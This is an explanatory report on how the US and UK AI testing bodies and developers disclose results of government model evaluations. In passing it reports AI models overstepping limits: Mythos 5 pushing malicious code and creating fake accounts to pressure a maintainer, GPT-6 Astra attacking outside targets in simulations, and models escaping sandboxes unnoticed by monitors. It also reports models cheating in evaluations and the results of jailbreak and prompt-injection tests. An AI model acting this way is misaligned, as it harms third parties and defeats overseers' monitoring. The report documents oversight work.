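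All of this moved work on the most sensitive models toward agencies that routinely keep their findings secret, whereas the center's mission is to lead *unclassified* evaluations. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, some officials thought the order had given a new group the work the center was already doing. However, the benchmarking process covers only hacking. The center also tests whether models can help with biological and chemical weapons, and the classification of hacking tests is no reason to stay silent about those tests.

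One week later, on 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the order. Gizmodo's account of the story names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials and links the decision to growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The center was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

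The evidence for this instruction is weaker than the number of articles about it suggests. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and nobody has published the text of an instruction. Senator Budd's letter cites the Journal's story. Transformer later stated as fact that the administration had stopped the reports, but cited no separate source. These accounts may all come from the same few people.

White House spokeswoman Liz Huston did not deny the story. She told the Journal only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" involving many agencies. That would be an odd response to a false report about a named official, though it doesn't confirm the story.

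Such a pause required no new law. Congress has not written the center's current responsibilities into statute, as Transformer noted, and the center had published its reports on models at the executive branch's discretion. Executive branch officials could presumably lift the pause just as quietly.

### Publication after the instruction

The center published its findings on GLM-5.2 five and a half weeks after the Journal's story, its Kimi K3 assessment six days later, and its GLM-5.3 assessment in September. Despite what officials said in June, the center was soon reporting on Chinese models faster than before. It published three reports on models in the 14 weeks after the story, compared with three in the 17 months before it.

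The instruction may have applied only to American models, or only to tests before release. Or officials may have allowed exceptions for Chinese models, or relaxed the rule after a few weeks. The publication record can't show which explanation is right, because the center had not been publishing pre-release reports on American models. If officials blocked a finished one, outsiders would have seen no change.

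The July reports show that there is no blanket ban on publishing results about hacking. The center publicly described how far Kimi K3 got through a simulated attack and which kinds of exploit it failed to build. If the worry in June was about revealing what AI can do for attackers, officials didn't apply it to Kimi K3.

That same summer, the Commerce Department used export controls to block American models, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, without publishing the center's findings on them. Transformer reported that the center seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and judged that the center's evaluations had little influence on the decision. The center's public reports include no results from that test, so customers who lost access could not read the government's technical assessment.

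If the pause was meant to last only while officials put the order into effect, it would naturally have ended in August, when the unreleased testing framework was completed, but nobody announced its end. In September, a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy produced 132 pages of records, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described as only a very partial disclosure. Trump meanwhile asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by November his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

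By then Fall had resigned too. The request that the center's staff report informally to a White House office became public on 8 November in the Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The two former officials who described it asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the center.

The center's official place in the government had not changed, and its web page still belonged to NIST. An arrangement made "informally" would leave little trace in public documents, so the claim is hard to verify or disprove. Critics told the Associated Press that the center's findings could be "altered or muted" to please the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president might bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. Neither side gave an example of the White House changing a finding.

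The Associated Press also stated that the center "has stopped publishing its research", which is too broad because the center had published its GLM-5.3 assessment only seven weeks earlier. According to the same story, members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had suddenly stopped, but the center had published two in July. The statement is accurate if it refers to reports devoted to American models, though those had stopped long before.

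Since 2025 the center has also continued to publish on methods, including papers on the statistics of AI evaluations and on monitoring models after release. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* has posts on competitions to attack AI systems and on how models cheat in tests. In the autumn of 2026 the center published advice on preparing for incidents while companies train and evaluate AI systems. On 24 November it asked for comments on draft guidance about uplift studies (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

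Other testers can use this guidance to improve their work, but it doesn't include the center's findings on particular models. In early December, NIST's news list had no model evaluation after the one on GLM-5.3 and no notice that the center would resume reports on American models. The newest item was the draft on uplift studies, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

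## What has the UK institute published, and what has it kept back?

The UK institute has continued to publish findings on named American models, including some from tests it ran before the models were released. But it doesn't report on every model it tests, and its published biology findings mostly don't identify the models tested.

### A narrow policy and a wider practice

In the AI Safety Institute's 2023 founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote of "publicly accountable evaluations" and said the institute would "make its work available to the world". Three months later, the institute offered only a "select portion" of its results.

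In an October 2024 post, the AI Security Institute argued that outside testers can support public confidence by checking companies' safety claims. That benefit depends on the public learning what the testers found. But the institute mentioned "several pre-deployment tests" in the post without giving the number of tests, the models tested or the results.

The institute's list of posts up to late October 2026 includes no revised policy on publishing results, but the institute now names models much more often and is more open about its methods, which the 2024 policy kept confidential. Within three months of that policy it had released Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, and it has since published benchmarks that test whether models can copy themselves or escape from a sealed test environment. By December 2025, the institute was withholding the details of "high-risk evaluation tasks",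 which it said was to prevent misuse.

### Results without names

The institute published its first results in May 2024, from tests it had run the month before on publicly available models. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported that the institute identified the models only as red, purple, green, blue and yellow. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of the institute's post, the testers used more than 600 private questions written by experts and found that several models had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology.

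The testers also sent the models a private set of harmful requests. When the testers made no attempt to trick them, the models complied with 8% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. After one attempted attack, the range rose to between 56% and 100%, and after five attempts the models complied with almost all of the requests, according to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*.

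These figures showed that safeguards were weak across the industry, but they were almost useless to someone choosing a product. Without an attack, the worst model complied with three and a half times as many harmful requests as the best, and customers couldn't tell which model was which. The company with the best safeguards couldn't get any credit for them either.

Outsiders couldn't check the work either. Tech.eu noted that nobody knew whether the institute had tested the latest versions. In October 2024 the institute described the exercise as a test of four models, although the results had used five color labels. Without the models' names, readers can't resolve the discrepancy. All of the models were already public, so the institute can't have withheld their names to protect an unreleased product.

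### Named models

The joint US–UK reports of late 2024 named both models and remain the fullest accounts of any British test. For more than eleven months afterwards, no post on the AI Security Institute's list named a tested model in its title or summary. Posts that did so then became frequent.

| Published | Models named | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 | Whether the models act against their developers' intentions |
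| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Hacking |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | How far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with the US center) | Hacking |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | An incident during the institute's own tests |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Unauthorized attacks in simulations |
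| October 2026 | Mythos 5 | Causes of the incident |
| December 2026 | Mythos 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon | Whether monitors can catch misbehaving models |

The September post shows how much the institute will publish about an American company's model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes an experiment its testers ran before OpenAI released the model. They gave GPT-6 Astra a hacking exercise to see whether it would attack targets outside it. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people's systems depend on. Other language models simulated the whole scenario through a tool called Petri, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did could reach a real computer.

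GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. The institute published the post and a technical report 25 days after the date on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

This shows that a particular model behaved worse than its predecessors. But the testers had switched off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity, so the comparison doesn't show how often the product customers use would complete an attack.

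The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also published findings that embarrassed it. On 28 July 2026 it discovered that models in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organizations on the internet. It had run the test 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorized actions. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. AISI (2026) later explained that in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, though no harm resulted.

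These counts are unusually specific but a poor basis for comparing products. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* noted that neither model was on sale in the configuration the institute tested.

A paper can also name one model and leave others anonymous. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the July test in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The abstract reports similar results "in other models across providers" but doesn't name the models, so a reader could easily conclude that the problem was mainly Anthropic's.

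### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 combines two years of tests on more than 30 systems. The institute said it wanted to show broad trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". The models came out between 2022 and October 2025, and the testers normally ran each task ten times per model.

Models' average success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. The length of hacking task they could complete unaided, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. On tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers, success rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, although the institute had seen no model try this spontaneously.

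The biology results are the most revealing, because the institute had refused to publish its biology findings on Sonnet and o1 a year earlier. This time it described a set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions and reported that models had overtaken experts with PhDs, who scored 38%, in 2024. In a study of people without scientific training, the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory were 4.7 times as high for those who used AI as for those who had only the internet. The institute gave a wide interval for this estimate, from 2.8 to 7.9.

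The institute was willing to publish how capable the leading models were, but not to link the findings to named products, so it didn't regard the whole subject as too dangerous to discuss. Sonnet and o1 may well be among the 30 systems, but readers can't work out their scores.

The main charts hide weaker results as well as model names. Many of them use a line that shows, for each date, the highest score of any tested model released by then. If three successive models scored 40%, 55% and 45%, the line would rise from 40% to 55% and stay there, and the third model's result would not appear in it. This is a sensible way to show what the most capable available model can do. It gives an upper limit for the other tested models but doesn't show how far below that limit each one scored.

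Pooling results matters more for safeguards, where the weakest model may pose the greatest risk. The institute's experts needed about 40 times as much effort to get past the safeguards of one model as they had for another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described this as an increase from minutes to several hours. It said protection "still varies across companies" but named none of them. The finding that every system had vulnerabilities applies to each product in the sample, but it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

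Anonymity has advantages for the institute. A developer may share a model more readily if a bad result won't appear in the press under its name, and an average over many models shows legislators where the technology is going better than a single score does. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* states that developers use the findings to strengthen safeguards, but readers who don't know which model failed can't check whether its developer fixed the fault or released the model unchanged.

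The institute belongs to an international network of testing bodies, whose members have published guidance on good practice. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends giving people enough information to understand, trust and responsibly use a result. The Trends Report meets this standard well for someone following the field but poorly for a hospital or bank deciding which model to buy.

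### Papers on methods

Much of the institute's output is about how to test or oversee models. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 interviews with experts at AI companies, governments, charities and universities to assess how monitoring might become harder. The paper is about AI in general and does not report how any particular model performed in a test.

Other papers from the institute give readers reason to be careful with any published score. In July 2026 it reported that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. It also showed that models can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so a low score may partly reflect the limit the testers set. Readers can't correct an older score for these effects without knowing how much that model cheated or how much better it would have done with more computing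 power.

### The December 2026 monitoring report

The institute's latest major publication, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026), mixes named and anonymous results. It came out on 2 December and draws on the institute's pre-deployment tests. Developers often have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

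*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), gives the main figures. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes.

In another test, the researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. The monitor could see only the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

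That 45% excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which were 64% of its runs in the test. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all its runs there. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. A newspaper reader who saw only the 45% figure would probably get an exaggerated idea of how the finished product behaves.

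The newest model in the comparison appears only as "DERWENT", and the institute did not disclose who made it. It escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts. The developer may not have released it yet, in which case the code name could protect a commercial secret while letting the institute report the trend without delay. The institute could then add the real name after release. Until then, readers know that some company has a model much harder to monitor than older ones, but they don't know whether they are already using it themselves.

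### What ministers and Parliament receive

Ministers and security officials have much closer contact with the institute than the public does. The founding paper provided for the institute to pass information to a risk unit in its own department. The institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and defense science agencies, according to the government's factsheet. In 2024 its advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. Transformer reported that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

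These arrangements give the government many opportunities to hear unpublished results, but they don't show which results it has heard. There is less evidence of what Parliament has heard. The AI Security Institute said in May 2024 that the Chancellor had used that year's Budget to announce its first test of a frontier model before deployment. Members of Parliament could therefore learn that the government had tested a model, but the institute's account added no details.

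The founding paper doesn't give members a procedure for seeing what the institute withholds. A member who asks about a particular model depends on a minister being willing to answer.

### The American request for first access

The institute can publish findings only on models it receives. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked for US officials to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models before the institute did. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, attributed Politico's account to a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. Stan reported that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day, so the evidence for it is stronger than for the reported instruction to the US center in June.

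The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The senior official said that this had been American policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Anthropic had said when it announced Mythos 5.1 that only a set of American organizations could use the model, and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that his staff didn't have access.

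The request may have affected more than one model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that on 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly said this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. Neither company confirmed the reasons.

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the Trump administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again give the institute early access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The monitoring report supports the Telegraph's account, since it includes results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the successor to the model Anthropic had withheld.

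If the institute had to wait out the 30 days that the June order can give the US government, it might have time for only its quickest tests before release, or for none. Its public reports already tend to appear after a model is on sale, so their dates might hardly change, but they would contain less. Developers would also have less chance to fix problems before customers encountered them.

A report from that period could also be missing because the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the July incident. On 1 October, the institute announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) that it had tightened its controls on internet access, had begun monitoring tests as they ran, and could now resume most of its work. If it published no hacking result for a model released in September, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had lacked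 access to the model, paused the test or withheld the findings.

American pressure doesn't seem to have stopped the institute from criticizing American companies. It published its unflattering findings on GPT-6 Astra four days after Politico's story.

### How far the two countries differ

The UK institute has published results from pre-release tests of named American models, covering hacking and whether models exceed their instructions, while the US center has devoted no report to an American model since 2024. Developers also publish some of the UK institute's findings. Transformer found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK institute and none by the US center.

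The institute's larger budget explains some of this, but the US center already has scores for American models, so a difference in what each government permits probably explains more.

The British record is still selective. By December 2025 the institute had studied more than 30 systems, but only five had been the named subject of a post in its list. Two were the models in the joint reports, and the other three were Claude models. That is about one in six, the same as the highest estimate for the US center's published share in May 2026. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one is a share of systems and the other a share of evaluations, and some British research papers may include scores for other named models. Even so, Britain's greater openness seems to lie more in which models it reports on than in how many.

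On biology, the American center has disclosed more about individual models than the UK institute has. It published scores for Sonnet and o1 when the UK institute withheld its own, and in 2026 it reported how well GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked sensitive biology questions. The UK institute's list has no post on the biological or chemical abilities of a named general-purpose model. Its two biology posts from October 2026 concern specialized protein models and whether coding agents can rebuild scientific tools. But the American tests of 2024 covered only ordinary laboratory work, so the difference may reflect what each body measured as much as how secretive it is.

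## What do developers say about government tests of their models?

When an agency publishes nothing about a test, the public may learn of it only from the developer, usually in a system card. The developer writes the card and decides which of the government's findings to include.

### How a government test gets into a system card

Companies have disclosed little about how they write these passages, but two of the passages share a phrase. In October 2024, Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* introduced the government testing of its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the words "As part of our continued effort to partner with external experts". Six weeks later, OpenAI used the same words in its o1 system card. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, or an agency may have suggested the wording to both. Neither passage identifies who drafted it or mentions an agency's approval.

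By September 2026 such passages could be much longer. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has two sections on the UK institute's tests, with findings and limitations. Some sentences protect the institute more than they help OpenAI, such as the statement that the institute "makes no claims about the overall monitorability of the model" and the mention of experiments it was still running. This suggests that the institute supplied or at least reviewed the text, but OpenAI doesn't explain the institute's role in drafting it.

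Developers appear to have wide freedom to omit information. Both 2024 cards acknowledged the government tests but gave no findings. In the summary of its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that an outside "partner" had seen the model exploit a weakness in a sandbox and read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. Readers of the summary can't tell whether the partner was a government, a nonprofit or a private company.

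Confidentiality terms may require some of these omissions, but outsiders cannot tell those from omissions the company prefers.

### Two accounts that readers can check

The 2024 cards are useful because the agencies later published their own reports on the same models.

Anthropic mentioned the joint testing of Sonnet twice, in almost identical sentences, but gave only its own conclusions. It judged that the model did not need the stricter protections its safety policy calls ASL-3, and reported that Sonnet had improved at certain types of hacking challenge. The agencies' report was roughly consistent with that. The UK institute found a small gain on apprentice-level tasks, and the US center found no real difference from the best older model.

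Anthropic's and the UK institute's accounts of Sonnet's safeguards differed more. Anthropic wrote that the model had become better at recognizing prompts meant to change its intended behavior, but gave no success rate for such attacks. It did report that the upgraded Sonnet correctly refused 89.2% of a public collection of toxic prompts, down from 96.4% for its predecessor. The upgraded model wrongly refused fewer harmless prompts on one test (5.3%, down from 11.0%) but more on another (4.3%, up from 1.7%). Under the UK institute's attack, it complied with 77.8% of harmful requests on the first attempt.

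These statements can all be true. The US center also found that the new Sonnet resisted one attack much better than the old Sonnet did. However, a customer who read that the model was better at recognizing such prompts couldn't have guessed how often an attack would succeed. Anthropic had the agencies' initial findings before the release but may not have been free to publish them.

For o1, the main detail OpenAI left out was which version the agencies had tested. In the web version of its card, OpenAI wrote that outside red-teamers had used a near-final version of the model and that several of its own safety tests had used the released one, but it wrote only that the government tests covered "a version of the o1 model". The agencies later identified this as an early version.

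OpenAI also described the o1 models as its most robust yet, citing large improvements on its hardest jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to defeat safeguards. The agencies' o1 report included no tests of safeguards, so readers still had to rely on OpenAI's own account.

Both companies' passages about government testing gave too little detail for readers to learn what the governments had found, though the agencies' reports did not show that either passage was false.

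### OpenAI's story of flaws found and fixed

A developer can also describe government tests outside a system card. OpenAI's post *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (12 September 2025) is a detailed example. It covers ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites and other software for a user, and GPT-5, both released that summer.

The US center had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its team understand how the product worked. The team later attacked the released product and found two new security vulnerabilities. At first the testers thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites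 they had logged into.

OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them, which is impressive. But the testers found them in a product already on the market, and OpenAI didn't say how long customers had been exposed or whether anyone had looked for earlier attacks of the same kind.

The UK institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through both releases. OpenAI gave the testers unusual access, including prototypes of the safeguards, models with some protections removed and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests without much change. After each round, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the institute attacked them again.

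The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI said that some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how it enforced its policies and some to further training of the classifiers that detect harmful content. It didn't say how many of the problems it had fully solved.

OpenAI also reported the institute's opinion that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. It wrote that by the end, a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while the attacker was developing it, so OpenAI would probably ban a real attacker before the attack was ready. The testers could apparently still find such attacks, but the post gives no success rate for them. It does give one for the US center's attack, which OpenAI had already fixed.

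The post is therefore informative but selective. It reports a fix for almost every flaw it describes, and it includes no finding that OpenAI disputed, chose not to fix or had yet to fix. There may have been no such findings, but a company has little reason to volunteer them. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes a similar account that Anthropic gave in the same month, in which government testers received early safeguards and their findings led to better defenses.

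### A card with unfavorable findings

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is evidence that companies sometimes publish unfavorable results. On the day it released the model, OpenAI reported that Astra had attacked outside targets in the UK institute's simulated hacking exercises. This happened in 60 of 499 runs when Astra's instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 runs when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra's actions included writing malicious code for another group's software project and inventing identities to deceive the project's developers.

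The card also includes the institute's reservations. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and the institute didn't yet know how much this affected the model's behavior. In a separate test, the institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

However, the card's passage on these tests doesn't compare Astra with OpenAI's earlier models. The institute published that comparison 25 days later, and Astra did worse than the earlier models. In the overview at the top of the card, OpenAI said Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at "staying within its authorized scope", based on its own tests, including a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

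Both claims may be right, since the tests put the models in different situations, and the institute may not have finished its comparison by the release date. But the overview does not mention the institute's attack results, so anyone who read only it would have seen only the favorable evidence. OpenAI revised the card on 9, 22 and 29 September, and the card's change log lists no update to the institute's findings.

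The card's figures on monitoring can also be compared with the institute's December report. In the card, OpenAI reported the institute's estimate that, without writing down its reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The December report put Astra at about 40 minutes and the previous best at about six. It is unclear why the estimates changed, but both documents put Astra far above the model it was compared with. The institute had warned in the card that it had little time and that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

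### Eight releases since 2025

The table covers eight releases by OpenAI and Anthropic, the first companies to sign testing agreements with the US center. It includes Claude Opus 5, for which Anthropic listed the UK institute's hacking tests alongside its own. The last column shows whether readers can compare the stated result with a report from the agency.

| Release | Tester named | Subject | Result stated | Whose words | Agency report on the same result |
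|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI, July 2025) | US center | Product security | Two flaws, fixed within one business day of the report | OpenAI | No |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | UK institute | Safeguards against biological misuse | More than a dozen vulnerability reports, some on ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI | No |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, June 2026) | UK institute | Safeguards | Several vulnerabilities | Anthropic, as summarized by Transformer | No, only on Mythos 5's behavior |
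| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI, 2026) | UK institute | Safeguards | Several vulnerabilities | OpenAI, as summarized by Transformer | No, only on GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, 2026) | UK institute | Hacking | Better than Opus 4.8 but weaker than Mythos 5, in all tests taken together | Anthropic | No |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, September 2026) | Unnamed "partner", possibly not a government | Sandbox escape | Read files outside its environment | Anthropic | No |
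| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | UK institute | Unauthorized attacks | Attacks in 60 of 499 simulated runs | OpenAI, attributed to the institute | Yes, 25 days later |
| Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, November 2026) | UK institute | Monitoring | Escaped the weakest sandbox unnoticed in 45% of attempts | UK institute | Yes, the source of the result |

For six of the eight releases, readers have only a developer's account of the result in the table. The institute published the Mythos 5.2 result on 2 December, 23 days after the launch announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

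The other large American developers offer less to compare. Google DeepMind and xAI announced their agreements with the US center only in May 2026, and Meta was not among the five companies that had one at the time. The UK institute's December report names Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so Google's models also undergo government tests. If the card for an older Meta or xAI model doesn't mention the US center, the most likely reason is that the company had no agreement with the center when the card was published.

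### What the channel is good for

The clearest advantage of developers publishing the results is speed. OpenAI published the institute's findings on GPT-6 Astra on release day, when customers were deciding whether to use it. The agencies' own first reports on Sonnet, o1 and GPT-6 Astra came 28, 13 and 25 days after release, respectively.

Developers can also report how they responded to test results, which agencies often can't. The 2024 agency reports revealed that Sonnet's safeguards failed but not what Anthropic did about it. OpenAI's 2025 post describes repairs and credits the government teams whose work led to them. Such accounts give legislators some evidence that the testing is useful. They also give companies a reason to keep cooperating, because companies can show customers that they respond when tests find problems.

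The main objection is that the company under test decides which findings to publish, where they appear and what appears alongside them. In the summary of its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic noted that tests by the nonprofit METR agreed with its own conclusion that the model remained well below its human engineers at AI research. Readers can't judge how much weight to give that agreement unless they know Anthropic would have reported a disagreement just as prominently.

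Outsiders can do little to check what developers say about these tests. A Norwegian research center reviewed the same card in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, but it aimed to assess the documentation, not test the models. Few researchers could repeat a government test that used a restricted model with its safeguards off. A card can also go out of date. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that the UK institute's updated tests of Claude Mythos showed that abilities can improve between versions of one model.

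A developer can also prevent a finding by withholding the model from the tester. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic did not give the UK institute Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time it had left the institute out. This was probably because the White House had requested first access. Weeks earlier, the institute had disclosed that the previous model, Mythos 5, took unauthorized actions against real targets. Ticong reported that Anthropic then ran its own simulations and found severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behavior. The institute had no chance to check the improvement before the release.

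The US center's work is even harder to trace in system cards. Transformer found that the cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable don't credit the center with finding any vulnerabilities. The center may have found none, tested too late for the cards to include its results, or reported flaws that it or the developers kept private.

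## What do the confidentiality terms say, and what may agencies lawfully withhold?

Neither the US center nor any developer appears to have published a testing agreement, so the wording of any confidentiality clause is not public. Only the parties know whether a developer may veto a finding, how long any duty of secrecy lasts, or whether it ends when the model goes on sale.

The law on withholding is public, and it protects what companies give the agencies better than what the agencies find out for themselves.

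### What is known of the agreements

The first US agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024. According to NIST, each company's memorandum of understanding "establishes the framework" for the center to receive major new models before and after their release. The parties would also jointly research how to measure and reduce risks, and the center, working closely with the UK institute, would suggest safety improvements. NIST did not mention confidentiality or publication.

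The joint reports on Sonnet and o1 are better evidence of the terms. They came out within four months of signing, so the memoranda must have allowed publication, at least with the company's consent.

The center has since replaced those terms. When NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said the center had renegotiated the two older agreements to follow the Commerce Secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's 2025 policy program. It did not list informing the public among the purposes, which were sharing information, helping companies improve their products voluntarily, and giving the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition.

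The new terms may be stricter about publication. The center's last report on an American model came out in December 2024, but NIST has not disclosed when the terms were renegotiated, so the timing can't confirm that they are stricter. When the center tests in a classified setting, classification rules would restrict the findings regardless of what the developer agreed to. Executive Order 14409 provides for separate nondisclosure terms for covered frontier models, and the government hasn't published those either.

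The British government has published general memoranda of understanding with Anthropic (February 2025) and OpenAI (July 2025). These are short statements of shared aims, such as using AI in public services, not contracts for testing particular models. The terms on which the UK institute receives unreleased models don't appear to be public. The institute's 2024 policy on publishing results is the closest available document, but it doesn't show what any one developer has agreed to. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra shows that the British terms can allow a developer to publish unfavorable findings on release day.

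### Why the legal form matters

A memorandum of understanding usually records what the parties intend to do, without creating duties a court would enforce. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the first two as "non-legally binding agreements", but NIST didn't describe them that way in its announcement. A memorandum can also contain a binding confidentiality clause, or the parties can sign a separate nondisclosure agreement.

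The legal position would be quite different if these were cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), which are contracts under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner do research together. The governing statute, available as OpenJurist's *15 USC 3710a*, prohibits the laboratory from disclosing the partner's trade secrets or confidential business information. It also allows the laboratory to withhold the results of the joint research for up to five years, if they are of a kind that would have counted as confidential business information had they come from the partner.

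Under a CRADA, the second protection could let the center treat some of its own measurements almost as if the developer had supplied them. Those measurements would be exempt from FOIA until the protection period ended.

NIST uses CRADAs for work on AI. In 2023 it required companies joining its AI safety consortium, a large group that advises on testing methods, to sign one. But when it announced the testing agreements, it called them memoranda in 2024 and just "agreements" in 2026. A spokesperson told Axios in 2026 that the two older partnerships were based on updated memoranda. The five-year protection therefore probably does not apply to the testing agreements, but only their texts could confirm this.

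An agency can't avoid its FOIA obligations by promising secrecy in a memorandum. But since 2019 such a promise has been a factor in whether a company's information counts as confidential, so the unpublished terms could affect the outcome of a request.

### How US law applies to a test result

When somebody requests a record under FOIA, the agency must release it unless one of nine exemptions applies. Since 2016, the agency may withhold exempt material only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm the interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. It must still release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. If the requester sues, the agency has to justify what it withheld.

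In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions allow agencies to withhold records but don't require them to. So FOIA rarely explains why the center hasn't published an unclassified finding of its own. FOIA also doesn't authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. The Justice Department interprets "Congress" here as each chamber and its committees, not individual members, so a senator who requests records alone may receive no more than a member of the public would.

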